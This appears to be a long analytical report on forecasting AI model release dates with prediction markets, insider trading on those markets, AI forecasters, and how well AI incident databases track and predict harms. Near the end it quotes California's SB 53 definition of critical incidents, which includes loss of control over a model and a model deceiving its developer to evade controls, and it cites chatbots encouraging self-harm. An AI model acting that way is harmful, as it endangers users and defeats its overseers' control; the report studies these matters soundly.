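Metaculus usually displays the middle half of the distribution. If it did so here, the forecasters gave roughly a 25% chance of a release before 11 November 2026, so their forecast was clearly too late, but they had not ruled out a release this early. Their median was 21 months after GPT-5, which was already shorter than two of the three earlier gaps. Hari counts 16 months from GPT-2 to GPT-3, 33 from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 29 from GPT-4 to GPT-5. GPT-6 came 13 months after GPT-5.

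Polymarket traders made the opposite mistake. In December 2025, they gave GPT-6 a 49% chance of launching by the end of June 2026, according to Kubinec's *Prediction markets*. It didn't, and the forecast scored 0.24, about the same as a coin toss. The Metaculus forecasters would have scored better on that deadline, because they considered such an early release unlikely, but much worse on a deadline of 30 September. Which group looks like the better forecaster can therefore depend on the deadline chosen.

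### Scores for three releases

Prices from closer to the event are available for three OpenAI releases. The GPT-5.5 prices date from a week before its launch on 23 April 2026, and the Astra prices come from the mid-August ladder. The third set dates from early September and comes from Polymarket's *GPT Astra 6.1+ released by...?*, where traders bet on when OpenAI would release an Astra model numbered 6.1 or higher. OpenAI released a qualifying model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November.

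| Contract | Price | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 by 23 April | 64% | Yes | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.5 by 30 April | 89% | Yes | 0.01 |
| Astra by 31 August | 13% | No | 0.02 |
| Astra by 15 September | 40% | Yes | 0.36 |
| Astra by 30 September | 78% | Yes | 0.05 |
| Astra 6.1+ by 31 October | 29% | No | 0.08 |
| Astra 6.1+ by 31 December | 74% | Yes | 0.07 |

The seven scores average 0.10, much better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. They amount to only three independent tests, because contracts on the same release tend to succeed or fail together. The average also depends on which deadlines are included. *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5* (Miller, 2026) notes that a contract on the same model with a 30 June deadline had stood at about 95%. Adding such easy contracts would lower the average even if the traders were no better at forecasting.

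The last two prices show the risk of reading too much into a good score. Total trading on the two contracts was $1, so the prices were close to untested quotes. They did well even though OpenAI's plan at the time, to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, failed.

The gamma model, which uses only past release dates, is a more demanding benchmark. The six gaps between OpenAI flagship releases known in mid-August average 56 days and give an estimated shape parameter of about 4. Given that OpenAI had released no new flagship by 14 August, the model puts the probability of a release by each of the five deadlines in the Astra ladder at 2%, 36%, 62%, 79% and 95%. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.06, compared with 0.09 for the market.

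The traders would have forecast this release slightly better by ignoring the news. Polymarket attributes their uncertainty to OpenAI's statement of 7 August that the model's cyber capabilities might be "critical", after which the company tightened its controls. Expecting a delay was reasonable, but OpenAI launched the model 56 days after the previous one. One release isn't enough to establish that a simple model generally beats the market, but it suggests that forecasters should compare every market price with the developer's usual time between releases before adopting it.

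### Astra or GPT-6?

In August 2026, the public knew that OpenAI's next model was Astra but not whether the company would also call it GPT-6. Kalshi had a ladder for each name. According to Hari, the rules were as follows:

- The GPT-6 contracts required "a model called GPT-6 or greater". Access had to be public, but access through an expensive subscription was enough.
- The Astra contracts accepted any model with Astra in its name, explicitly including "GPT-6 Astra". They also accepted the same underlying model under any other name.

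A model called GPT-6 Astra would therefore satisfy both rules, while one called Astra or GPT-5.7 would satisfy only the second. Leaving aside the small chance of a GPT-6 that wasn't Astra,

P(GPT-6 by the deadline) = P(Astra by the deadline) × P(the name includes GPT-6, given that release).

Dividing the first price by the second gives the market's estimate for the name. All rows use Kalshi prices except the mid-August row, which uses Polymarket. Orrery's *Will GPT-6 be released by September 15, 2026?* (2026), which tracks Polymarket prices, listed GPT-6 at 21 cents.

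| Time | GPT-6 | Astra | Implied chance of the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-August | 21 cents | 40 cents | 53% |
| 1 September, evening | 49 cents | 82 cents | At most 60% |
| 2 September, 11 a.m. | 19 cents | At least 93 cents | At most 20% |
| 2 September, 3 p.m. | 88 cents | 98.5 cents | 89% |

In the middle two rows, the Astra contract's deadline was about two weeks earlier than the GPT-6 contract's. With the later deadline, the Astra contract's price would have been the same or higher, so the ratio is an upper limit.

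On 1 September, traders were fairly confident that the release would happen that month but unsure of the name. Someone who saw only the 49-cent price could have thought they saw an even chance of a release.

OpenAI launched the model as GPT-6 Astra. The GPT-6 and Astra contracts with later September deadlines should both have paid out under the wording of their rules.

The price of the GPT-6 contract was a better forecast in late April than on the morning of 2 September, the day before the launch:

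| Date in 2026 | Exchange | Price of GPT-6 by the end of September | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late April | Polymarket | About 70% | 0.09 |
| August | Polymarket | 43% | 0.32 |
| 30 August | Kalshi | 46% | 0.29 |
| 2 September, 11 a.m. | Kalshi | 19% | 0.66 |
| 2 September, 3 p.m. | Kalshi | 88% | 0.01 |

Orrery's *GPT-6 released by…?* gives both the April and August prices. Polymarket's rule was looser than Kalshi's because it also accepted a model "recognized as a successor to GPT-5", so the two exchanges' prices are not perfectly comparable. But this difference can't explain Kalshi's jump from 19% to 88% within four hours.

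Hari found no OpenAI statement that explained the jump, and argued that such a move was evidence of traders' conviction rather than of the name. The buyers were right, as became clear a day later. Some may have had private information or seen a leak that few others noticed. But earlier on the day of the jump, the price had fallen from 61 to 17 cents, also without any published news, and that move was in the wrong direction. A forecaster watching at the time had no good way to tell which move to trust.

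### Limited access and other disputes over rules

Polymarket also put the chance that Astra would be out by 3 September at 85.5% the day before. OpenAI announced the model in mid-afternoon on 3 September, according to *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026). However, OpenAI at first gave access only to selected organisations, and Polymarket's rules excluded private access. Under a literal reading of those rules, the contract should have resolved to No, giving the traders a Brier score of 0.73. If the announcement had been enough, the score would have been 0.02.

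When users disagree about such a case on Polymarket, anyone can challenge the proposed result by staking $750, according to Blockport's *Polymarket $150M Bitcoin-sale dispute goes to UMA token vote*. If the challenge goes through several rounds, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote on the outcome, with more votes for those who hold more tokens. Polymarket has little power to overrule them. A forecaster who uses the price is therefore partly predicting how these voters would read the rules.

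Markets on the "best" AI model have the same problem. Kalshi and Polymarket both settle them with Arena's text leaderboard, but Kalshi lists individual models and Polymarket lists companies, and the exchanges check the leaderboard two hours apart. Two markets that look equivalent can therefore resolve differently, and both be correct. According to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026), all of Kalshi's listed models lost in July, September and October 2026, while Polymarket paid out on Anthropic twice and then on Google.

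### How far can market prices be trusted in general?

Three releases are too few to test calibration, so evidence has to come from other subjects. An informal analysis with data from April 2026 covered 7,661 settled yes-or-no contracts on Polymarket, about 2,000 of which had enough price history to compare horizons. The Brier score was 0.025 a day before settlement and 0.042 a month before, and accuracy differed between categories.

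These scores are excellent, but many of the questions were probably easy, because a ladder includes contracts whose outcome is almost certain well before the deadline. In August 2026, for example, traders could bet on whether GPT-6 would come out by the 7th, 14th, 21st and 31st, and the first three contracts were worth almost nothing shortly before they expired. Correctly pricing such contracts near zero improves the average score but gives little evidence of whether the 43% for September was sensible.

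Prices in the middle of the range are more informative. Of the 29 contracts priced between 65% and 75%, 96.5% came true. The analysis notes that this could be noise, but if the contracts were independent and each had a 70% chance, a result at least that extreme would occur only about once in 2,300 samples. More likely, some contracts were about the same event, or the selection favoured contracts that came true. The data excluded cancelled contracts and questions with more than two answers, and the analysis didn't check for disputed settlements. These results are not a test of how well markets forecast release dates.

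A study in the magazine Asterisk (2026) narrowed about 194,000 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket to 6,797 whose subjects could be useful to people other than the bettors. It compared prices 7, 30 and 90 days before settlement with the outcomes. Among markets that ran for at least 90 days, those with more trading were more accurate, but there was no statistically significant relationship in shorter ones. Brier scores for the 6,797 markets improved until early 2025 and then got slightly worse, though that change might be due to chance.

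The study found a few dozen markets on AI, with $25 million in bets on which company would have the top model, and concluded that they weren't good enough to help anyone choose a supplier or design a regulation. Its author runs FutureSearch, which provides AI forecasters, and so has a commercial interest in what replaces prediction markets. The criticism still seems fair for many release contracts. As of June 2026, only 202 people had traded the Polymarket contract on whether GPT-6 would be released by 30 September, for a total of about $10,000, according to Struct's *Will GPT-6 be released by September 30, 2026?* A single trader can easily move the price in a market that small.

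### What is known about insider trading

The best-informed traders in a small market on a company's own plans may be its employees. OpenAI has confirmed that in 2026 it dismissed an employee who, according to an internal message from executive Fidji Simo, had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* reproduces much of WIRED's original report. OpenAI didn't name the employee or describe the trades, so it isn't publicly known whether they were about release dates.

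Other insider trading on OpenAI's releases is suspected but not confirmed. Unusual Whales, a financial data company, searched Polymarket's public ledger, which lists every trade but not the traders' names. It flagged 77 positions taken since March 2023, in 60 wallets (accounts on the ledger), as possible insider trades. They included bets on the release dates of GPT-5, the video generator Sora and OpenAI's web browser.

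Unusual Whales chose the positions by the age of the account, its trading history and the size of the bet, among other factors. In its strongest example, 13 new wallets bet a total of $309,486 on the correct outcome in the 40 hours before the browser launch. That is hard to attribute to luck, but one person may have controlled several of the wallets, and a rumour could have attracted many new bettors at once. The pattern would be more convincing alongside a count of new wallets that made large bets on OpenAI launches and lost.

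The case of GPT-5.2 is weaker. In early December 2025, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 between them, as The Information reported. But the public had good reasons to expect a release, because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had declared a "code red" after Google launched Gemini 3.

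Kubinec doubted the suspicions, asking why anyone with a job at OpenAI would risk it for a few thousand dollars. An employee's later dismissal weakens this argument, since at least one person there took such a risk, but it doesn't show that employees placed the bets on GPT-5.2.

### Do insiders make prices more useful?

Some supporters of prediction markets welcome informed insiders. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, said that the market "creates this financial incentive to divulge information", according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. For example, an employee who knows that a launch is tomorrow might buy 10,000 contracts at an average of 70 cents, pushing the price from 50 cents to 90. The Brier score of a forecast based on the price would then improve from 0.25 to 0.01.

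The employee's $3,000 profit comes from the people who sold. If this happens often, ordinary traders will demand better prices or leave, and the market will have less information on days when no insider is trading. An employee who can influence a launch date or a model's name could also profit by changing the outcome, and the price would then be accurate only because the employee manipulated the event.

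The benefit is smaller still because the bets come late. The flagged bets on the browser came within 40 hours of the launch, and those on GPT-5.2 within about a week. An outside tester or a regulator who needs a month to prepare gains little from a price that becomes accurate the day before. Insiders might trade earlier if it were legal, but plans are less certain then, as the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra showed.

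The strongest case against tolerating insider trading comes from prediction markets on subjects other than AI. CBS News' *Suspected insider accounts net $2.4 million on Polymarket Iran war bets* (2026) reports that one firm found suspected insiders won 98% of their bets on the war. If the suspicion is correct, those trades could have exposed military plans. A leaked launch date is far less dangerous, but a contract on a security incident could give an employee a reason to keep quiet about a weakness or to time its disclosure for profit.

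Companies can get some of the benefit without outside betting. Kubinec reports that Google and Anthropic have internal prediction markets where employees bet play money on questions such as when a team will finish a project. These forecasts are probably much better informed than Polymarket's, but outsiders can't see them.

### The rules as of late 2026

OpenAI prohibits employees from using confidential information for personal gain, explicitly including in prediction markets. Kalshi bans insider trading and excluded two people for it around the time of the OpenAI dismissal, though neither case involved AI. Its chief executive, Tarek Mansour, argues that transparent trading helps to expose insiders (Stephanie, 2026, *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*). The Unusual Whales analysis partly supports him, because a public ledger made it possible, but the ledger didn't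 name traders, so the analysis could only raise suspicion.

In the United States, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) claims authority over insider trading on these markets under its Rule 180.1, which it modelled on the main anti-fraud rule for shares. The legal question remains open, and de Silva (2026) argues in *CFTC Trading Rule Can't Police Prediction Markets Yet* that the rule does not yet cover them.

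On 23 November 2026 the CFTC also published a final rule on data reporting. According to CNA's *CFTC finalises permanent data-reporting rules for event contracts*, it replaces staff letters dating back to 2017 and comes with a guidebook on information that identifies traders. The rule doesn't itself prohibit any trades, but better records should make suspicious ones easier to trace. National Law Review's *CFTC Finalizes Event-Contract Data Reporting Rule* (2026) reports that the first requirements apply 60 days after official publication, so late January 2027 at the earliest, and some others no earlier than 26 July 2027.

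### AI forecasters against people

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks AI models 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half come from data series such as inflation rates, and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) compares the models with superforecasters, people with an exceptionally good forecasting record. As of October 2025, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101, adjusted for question difficulty (lower is better). The median member of the public had fallen from second place to 22nd within a year.

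A straight line through the models' past scores reaches the superforecasters' score in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common, so the ranking compares them only indirectly, through other models that link the two sets of questions.

Some of the models' success also came from the market price, which several models repeated when the question included it. GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, and 26 of 122 were identical to them. A forecaster who treats such an answer as independent of the market is counting the market price twice.

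Metaculus has run contests between professional forecasters and the best bots (AI systems that research and submit forecasts automatically). The professionals won all four quarterly comparisons from mid-2024 to mid-2025, although one margin was small enough to be due to chance. As of May 2026, they were still ahead of individual AI models without special software.

Other results suggest a smaller gap. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026) points out that the comparison of individual models leaves out systems built for forecasting, which guide a model through research and several drafts. Metaculus estimated that such software improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a tournament of about fifty questions, a bot from the company Preseen came third behind two people.

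Astral Codex Ten concludes that the best people and the best bots are too close to separate. That seems about right for individuals, since fifty questions leave a lot of room for luck. Preseen's bot was in 40th place partway through the summer tournament, and only two of the ten best people from spring were in the top ten again. The article also repeats a founder's claim that his AI turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, but gives no independent check of the accounts. If bots do trade on that scale, market prices already partly reflect AI forecasts.

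### Can AI systems forecast AI releases?

None of these results includes a separate score for release dates, and good general scores may not carry over to them. Astral Codex Ten notes, for example, that AI specialists have sometimes predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters.

Hari reports a small direct test from the afternoon of 2 September 2026. Six AI models received the rules of the Kalshi contracts and a dated list of news about Astra, but no market prices. The table compares their median answers with the prices at the time. All four contracts should have settled as yes.

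| Contract | AI panel | Kalshi | Panel's Brier score | Kalshi's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra before 18 September | 66.5% | 97.5% | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Astra before 1 October | 83.5% | 98.5% | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| GPT-6 before 16 September | 24% | 86.5% | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| GPT-6 before 1 October | 32% | 88% | 0.46 | 0.01 |

The panel did badly mostly because it underestimated the chance that the model would be called GPT-6. It put that chance at 39%, since OpenAI had used only "Astra" in five official statements and had recently preferred names like GPT-5.5. This was a sensible reading of the public evidence. Four hours earlier, when Kalshi's price for GPT-6 before October was 19%, the panel's 32% would have been the better forecast. The panel correctly expected a release but gave it too low a probability. Several models factored in a possible government review and OpenAI's record of delays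 after promising something "soon".

The list of news was essential because without it a language model has only its training data to draw on. Training data that end in December 2025 would cover OpenAI's releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 but none from 2026. If asked in August 2026 when the next flagship will be released, a model trained on those data might treat GPT-5.2 as the newest model and estimate the time between releases from two gaps, of 97 and 29 days. The basic models on ForecastBench have no access to news, so their scores are a poor guide to this kind of question.

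Web search makes AI forecasts much more accurate. In a live test of the AIA Forecaster, switching off search made its Brier score 3.6 times as high (lower is better). But a search can also return the market price, which makes it hard to tell whether the system worked out the answer or copied it. Tests on past releases can also mislead, because a newer model's training data may include the release dates.

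Even a fair test would produce results that quickly go out of date. ForecastBench ranks a new model only after 50 days, because a reliable score requires about that many days of predictions. OpenAI's flagships have come out 56 days apart on average, so by the time a model has a score, its successor may be about to launch.

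## What do incident counts measure, and how well have they been forecast?

Unlike model releases, AI incidents have no complete public record. Forecasters therefore predict how many incidents a database will record, and that number depends partly on how its operators find incidents, tell them apart and date them.

### Why two databases disagree

The AI Incident Database has one entry for the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, while the OECD's monitor has at least three. Their totals differ by much more. According to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026*, the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024. The OECD monitor recorded 435 in January 2026, and its six-month average was 326 a month, nearly as many as the AI Incident Database recorded for all of 2025.

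The definitions don't explain this gap. The AI Incident Database counts alleged harms and near harms. The OECD counts only events that led to actual harm as incidents, and classes events that could plausibly lead to harm separately as "hazards". If anything, this narrower definition should make the OECD's total smaller.

The main reason is that the two collect cases differently. Human editors review each submission to the AI Incident Database, which keeps quality high but slows the work. The OECD monitor uses software to gather news stories in many languages, so it covers more places but often lists the same event several times.

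Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor and the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm among users in the United States, or failed to discourage it. For 2025, the OECD monitor had 77 matching entries. Removing duplicates and articles about the problem in general left three individual cases. The AI Incident Database had 12 matches, six of which were individual cases.

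The ratio of 77 to three can't be generalized to the whole OECD monitor, because it comes from only one topic, and lawsuits over chatbot suicides probably attracted more repeat coverage than most incidents do. But it is a good reason not to treat the monitor's monthly total as a count of separate events.

For a forecasting question, the AI Incident Database is probably a better choice than the OECD monitor, because its entries are easier to check. Stanford HAI also prefers the database for its stable records. The OECD monitor allows only 100 results per download, which makes an independent recount laborious. The main drawback of the AI Incident Database is its bias towards English-language news and prominent cases.

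### Use, harm per use and the chance of a report

Three things can change a count even if the database's operators never change their methods:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × chance that a harm reaches the database

Mengesha and colleagues estimated the first two for chatbots and self-harm. The table adds the number of individual cases they found in the AI Incident Database:

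| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which US users sought support over suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Share in which the chatbot encouraged it or failed to discourage it | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |
| Conversations with such a reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Individual cases in the database | 2 | 6 | × 3 |
| Cases in the database per million such replies | 0.8 | 1.5 | × 1.8 |

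On these estimates, the number of recorded cases tripled even though the harm per conversation fell by almost half, because use of chatbots tripled and the chance of a case reaching the database rose by 80%.

The estimates are rough because Mengesha and colleagues applied two figures published by OpenAI to every company's chatbots: the share of its users who show signs of suicidal planning and the share of its models' replies that are poor. After allowing for errors of up to a factor of two, they give a 59% chance that harm per conversation fell while use rose, a 10% chance that the problem got worse on both measures, and a 32% chance that the change was too small to classify.

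The last row of the table is even weaker evidence. The database mostly records deaths and injuries rather than bad replies, so a change in severity would also change the count. The difference between six cases and two could also be chance, because if the rate of recorded cases had stayed the same, at least six of the eight would have fallen in 2025 about 14% of the time.

A harm has to pass six stages before it is counted in an incident database. Someone must notice it, recognise that an AI system was involved, keep a record and tell others. The database then has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit the database's definition of an incident. If each stage had a 70% chance of success, only 12% of harms would be counted. Raising one stage to 95%, perhaps because journalists have become more interested, would increase the count by 36% even if the number of harms stayed the same.

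Developers can miss incidents too. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Slow and diffuse harms are the least likely to be noticed. A credit-scoring model that disadvantages people in certain postcodes, in a country with little English-language press, could run for years without anyone adding it to an incident database.

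Surveys avoid some of these filters by asking organisations directly. In a survey by Stanford HAI and the consulting firm McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, while the AI Incident Database's yearly total rose by 55%. But among organisations that had incidents, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. This is some evidence that incidents increased, though the survey covers businesses and not, for example, private victims of scams.

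### Late reports and nowcasting

A count for the last few months is nearly always too low, because some incidents have happened but nobody has reported them yet. Nowcasting corrects for this by estimating the final total from the reports received so far. The simplest version is

estimated total = reports so far / share of reports expected by now

Suppose that a database usually receives 40% of a month's incidents by the end of that month, 70% a month later, 85% after two months and 95% after three. At the end of October, an invented record looks like this:

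| Month of the incident | Reports so far | Share expected by now | Estimated total | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | 19 | 95% | 20 | 19–22 |
| August | 17 | 85% | 20 | 17–24 |
| September | 14 | 70% | 20 | 15–27 |
| October | 10 | 40% | 25 | 15–39 |

The raw counts fall by almost half between July and October, while the corrected ones stay level and then rise. The rise may not be real, because October's interval easily includes 20. The intervals also assume that the expected shares are known exactly. If October's true share were 30% instead of 40%, the estimate would be 33 incidents, and at 50% it would be 20.

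The shares have to be estimated from past reporting delays. For self-driving cars, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a mean delay of 170 days between an incident and a report in the AI Incident Database. The curve fitted to these delays has a median of about 17 days, so a minority of very late reports raises the mean.

The 75 incidents had 565 reports in total. If the mean delay covers all the reports, an article about a trial years after a crash would raise it, even if the public knew about the crash from the first day. Only the delay to the first report matters for counting incidents, and it is probably shorter.

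Abraham and colleagues corrected only the last six months of their record, because 95% of the observed delays were shorter than that. Their fitted curve implies longer delays, with 59% of reports arriving within 30 days, 82% within six months and 88% within a year, so a forecaster who trusts the curve would have to correct many more months.

Nowcasting adjusts recent incident counts for late reports by assuming that future reports will arrive with the same delays as past ones, so it fails when those delays change. For example, a developer might search its old logs and disclose several incidents at once, which adds reports to months that had seemed complete.

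### A test with self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are one of the few areas where researchers can compare a news-based record with a nearly complete one. California requires companies that test these cars on public roads to report each collision to its Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days. The companies must also report how many miles the cars drove, so researchers can calculate collisions per mile.

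Abraham and colleagues wanted to know whether the AI Incident Database alone could reveal the state of the problem. They borrowed their method from disease surveillance:

1. **Delay correction.** They raised the counts for recent months to allow for missing reports.
2. **Exposure adjustment.** They divided the number of incidents by the miles driven, where they had the data.
3. **Media adjustment.** The general method estimates how much public attention, measured by Google searches, inflates the count. They judged this unnecessary for cars because surges in coverage after fatal crashes were brief.
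4. **A hidden Markov model.** This assumes that each month belongs to one of several unseen states, such as "calm" or "crisis", each with its own typical count. It estimates the probability of every state in every month and the chance of moving between them.
5. **Changepoint detection.** An algorithm called PELT splits the record into periods with different average levels. It adds a break only if the better fit outweighs a fixed penalty.

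They then used the level and recent trend of the counts to assign each month to one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated".

The adjusted database was a poor substitute for the collision reports. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Shifting the database by two months to allow for slow reporting raised the correlation only to 0.199, which could still be due to chance.

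The phases matched in 15.3% of months, and chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the two series achieved:

kappa = (15.3 − 9.7) / (100 − 9.7) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 no more than chance. This result is slightly unfair to the database. In 46 of the 85 months that Abraham and colleagues compared, it had no incidents at all, which put those months in the "no evidenced occurrence" phase. The DMV record never had that phase, so agreement in those months was impossible. In the other 39 months, the phases matched 13 times, or a third of the time. That is still too low to rely on. (January 2019 to February 2025 is also only 74 months, so either the dates or the number of months must be wrong.)

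The breaks in the two series matched little better. PELT found three breaks in the database series and five in the collision reports, and only two coincided, in February 2021 and November 2024.

The clearest failure came after October 2023, when a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian and the company suspended its operations. Cruise's collisions in the DMV record fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. But the average number of incidents in the AI Incident Database rose over the next six months, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to the surge in coverage. A forecaster relying on the database would have seen a growing problem just after Cruise had taken its cars off the road.

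### Could better modelling have rescued the count?

Some of the disagreement comes from the models. The database recorded at most four car incidents in any month and none in 57% of months. Because the counts took only five values, the hidden Markov model assigned roughly one state to each value. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the model's assumption of normally distributed variation does not suit such data, and that they chose six states to match their six phases. They recommend a Poisson version.

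The phase assignments are also sensitive to the choice of threshold. Raising the threshold for a high level of risk to half a standard deviation above the mean moves 26 months, a fifth of the record, from "endemic and unmitigated" to "endemic and mitigated".

The choice of date changes both the trend and the variation in incident counts. The expected number of incidents grew by about 44% every 37 months when counted by event date, but declined when counted by report date. The monthly counts by event date had a mean of 0.62 and a variance of 0.75, close to the equal mean and variance of a Poisson process. In the analysis by report date, the variance was at least 12 times the mean.

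Miles driven should have been the most useful addition. In the four years with mileage data, the database has 39 incidents and self-driving cars drove 23.4 million miles in California, which gives 1.67 incidents per million miles. The number of incidents stayed flat while the rate per mile fell. Abraham and colleagues suggest that the incidents are explained by growing use rather than growing danger. That is plausible, but chance alone could easily have produced the decline in the rate (p = 0.274). The rate also divides incidents from several states by miles driven only in California.

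The same study uses an ARIMA model, a standard method that projects a series from its own recent values and errors, to forecast 0.8 car incidents a month from March 2025 to February 2026. The 95% interval runs from −0.9 to 2.5, although the number of incidents can't be negative. A Poisson distribution with the same mean avoids this problem and gives a 45% chance of no incidents in a month and a 5% chance of three or more.

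Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should read the reports instead of relying on the models. To demonstrate this, they left out Tesla's cars, which had human supervision, and looked at where each incident happened. They identified three turning points: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's expansion in California in 2022, and Cruise's exit after October 2023.

This reading makes more sense than the model's phases, but it does not test expert judgement, because Abraham and colleagues already knew the history of both companies and no independent panel took part. To test expert judgement properly, researchers would ask experts to assign phases month by month, using only the reports available at the time, and then compare their answers with the DMV record.

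### A forecast of incidents up to 2030

The car study mostly describes the past. In 2025, a team at an AI forecasting hackathon tried to predict the AI Incident Database's yearly totals up to 2030. Its forecast placed first among more than 35 entries.

The team used Poisson regression, a trend model of the kind described earlier. The model gave recent years more weight and let the growth rate change in 2021, when incidents began to increase faster. A second model divided each total among seven types of risk, such as misinformation and malicious use.

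To express uncertainty, the team simulated many possible futures with different growth rates and random variation. It used the middle 90% of the simulated totals as its 90% interval.

The team tested the model by forecasting each year from 2022 to 2024 using only data from earlier years. It compared the results with a simple baseline, the average of the previous three years scaled up by recent growth. The table gives the counts the team used. The baseline's error for 2022 is calculated from its reported average.

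| Year | Recorded incidents | Model's forecast | Model's miss | Baseline's miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 98 | 91 | 7 | 3 |
| 2023 | 149 | 120 | 29 | 21 |
| 2024 | 215 | 204 | 11 | 55 |
| Average miss | | | 15.7 | 26.4 |

The model's average error was much smaller than the baseline's, but only because of 2024. The baseline was closer in the other two years, and all three of the model's forecasts were too low. The test was also easier than a real forecast, because the team chose 2021 for the bend after seeing how fast incidents grew in the following years.

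The test of the intervals was even weaker, because the team adjusted the intervals' width until they covered the outcomes of all three test years. A slightly narrower setting had missed 2023. Even without this adjustment, three successes would be little evidence, because intervals that are right only half the time would cover all three outcomes about 12% of the time.

The median forecasts grow by about 45% a year:

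| 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 302 | 438 | 628 | 907 | 1,318 | 1,902 |

For 2030, the 90% interval is about 1,250 to 2,500 incidents. The team summarised this as a 6- to 11-fold increase over 2025, taking 215 as the 2025 count. But its tables give 215 as the count for 2024 and 302 as the forecast for 2025, so the 6- to 11-fold increase covers six years, from 2024 to 2030. Measured from the 2025 forecast, the increase is about 4- to 8-fold.

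The interval is also narrow for a forecast five years ahead. To reach even its lower end, the count would have to grow from 302 by an average of 33% a year until 2030. The model gives slower growth only about a 5% chance, although new safeguards, changes in news coverage or a shortage of editors could all slow the count. The team noted that one person had compiled half of the database's reports.

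The forecast can't show a decline because the team adjusted the totals so that they never fall from one year to the next, and did the same for each type of risk within the forecast period. Yet recorded privacy and security incidents fell from 14 in 2023 to 12 in 2024. By ruling out such declines, the model's interval excludes some outcomes that could easily happen.

### How the forecast has done so far

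The forecast of 302 incidents for 2025 was too low. The trade magazine Voice&Data (2026) reported 346, based on an analysis of the database by the news site Cybernews, and Stanford HAI later reported 362. The forecast was 13% below the first figure and 17% below the second.

This was the team's fourth forecast in a row that was too low, even though, unlike in the tests, the team already had part of the year's data when it made the forecast during 2025. To estimate the full year, it divided the total so far by the share of the annual total that the database had usually reached by the same month. This is similar to nowcasting, but it doesn't correct for incidents that had happened but weren't yet in the database. The team acknowledged this limitation, which probably explains part of the error.

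A much simpler method, assuming that 2024's growth rate would repeat in 2025, would have done slightly better. The count grew by 44% in 2024, from 149 to 215, so this method would have forecast 310 for 2025.

The forecast of how incidents would divide by type of risk seems to have been even less accurate. The team's median for all malicious use in 2025 was 76 incidents, fewer than the 83 recorded in 2024. Cybernews counted 132 cases of fraud alone. The two may have classified some incidents differently, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. One likely cause is that the team blended its estimated shares with an equal split among the seven types, which lowers the forecast for the largest type and raises it for the smallest.

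The later counts also change the forecast error for 2024. The model's forecast of 204 was 5% below the 215 incidents known to the team, but 12% below the 233 that Stanford HAI gives. Editors keep adding older cases, which tends to increase the error of forecasts that were too low and reduce the error of those that were too high. A question such as "Will the database record more than 350 incidents for 2025?" could resolve as no with the count of 346 and as yes with the count of 362, so its resolution rule has to state the date on which the total will be checked.

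The early evidence for 2026 again points above the forecast. The database added 148 incident numbers from May through July, or about 49 a month. The forecast of 438 for the year implies about 37 a month. If the faster pace held all year, the total would be around 590.

This comparison is rough because some of the new entries were for incidents from earlier years, and these three months included the break-in at Hugging Face and the disclosures that followed. But 2025's growth rate also suggests that the forecast of 438 incidents for 2026 may be too low. The count grew 55% in 2025, to 362, and the same growth in 2026 would bring it to about 560. For the forecast to be right, growth would have to slow to 21%, which is possible but would be a sharp change.

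The hackathon forecast got the broad direction right, as most people would have expected. Its yearly totals seem usable as a cautious lower estimate for the next year or so. Its figures for 2030 are much less reliable, because a small error in the growth rate compounds over five years.

### What mandatory reporting could change

New laws could raise the chance that an incident is reported, which would make old and new counts hard to compare. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) already requires leading developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours in urgent cases. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027 and uses the same definition of these incidents, according to Sidhu and colleagues.

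That definition is narrow. It covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

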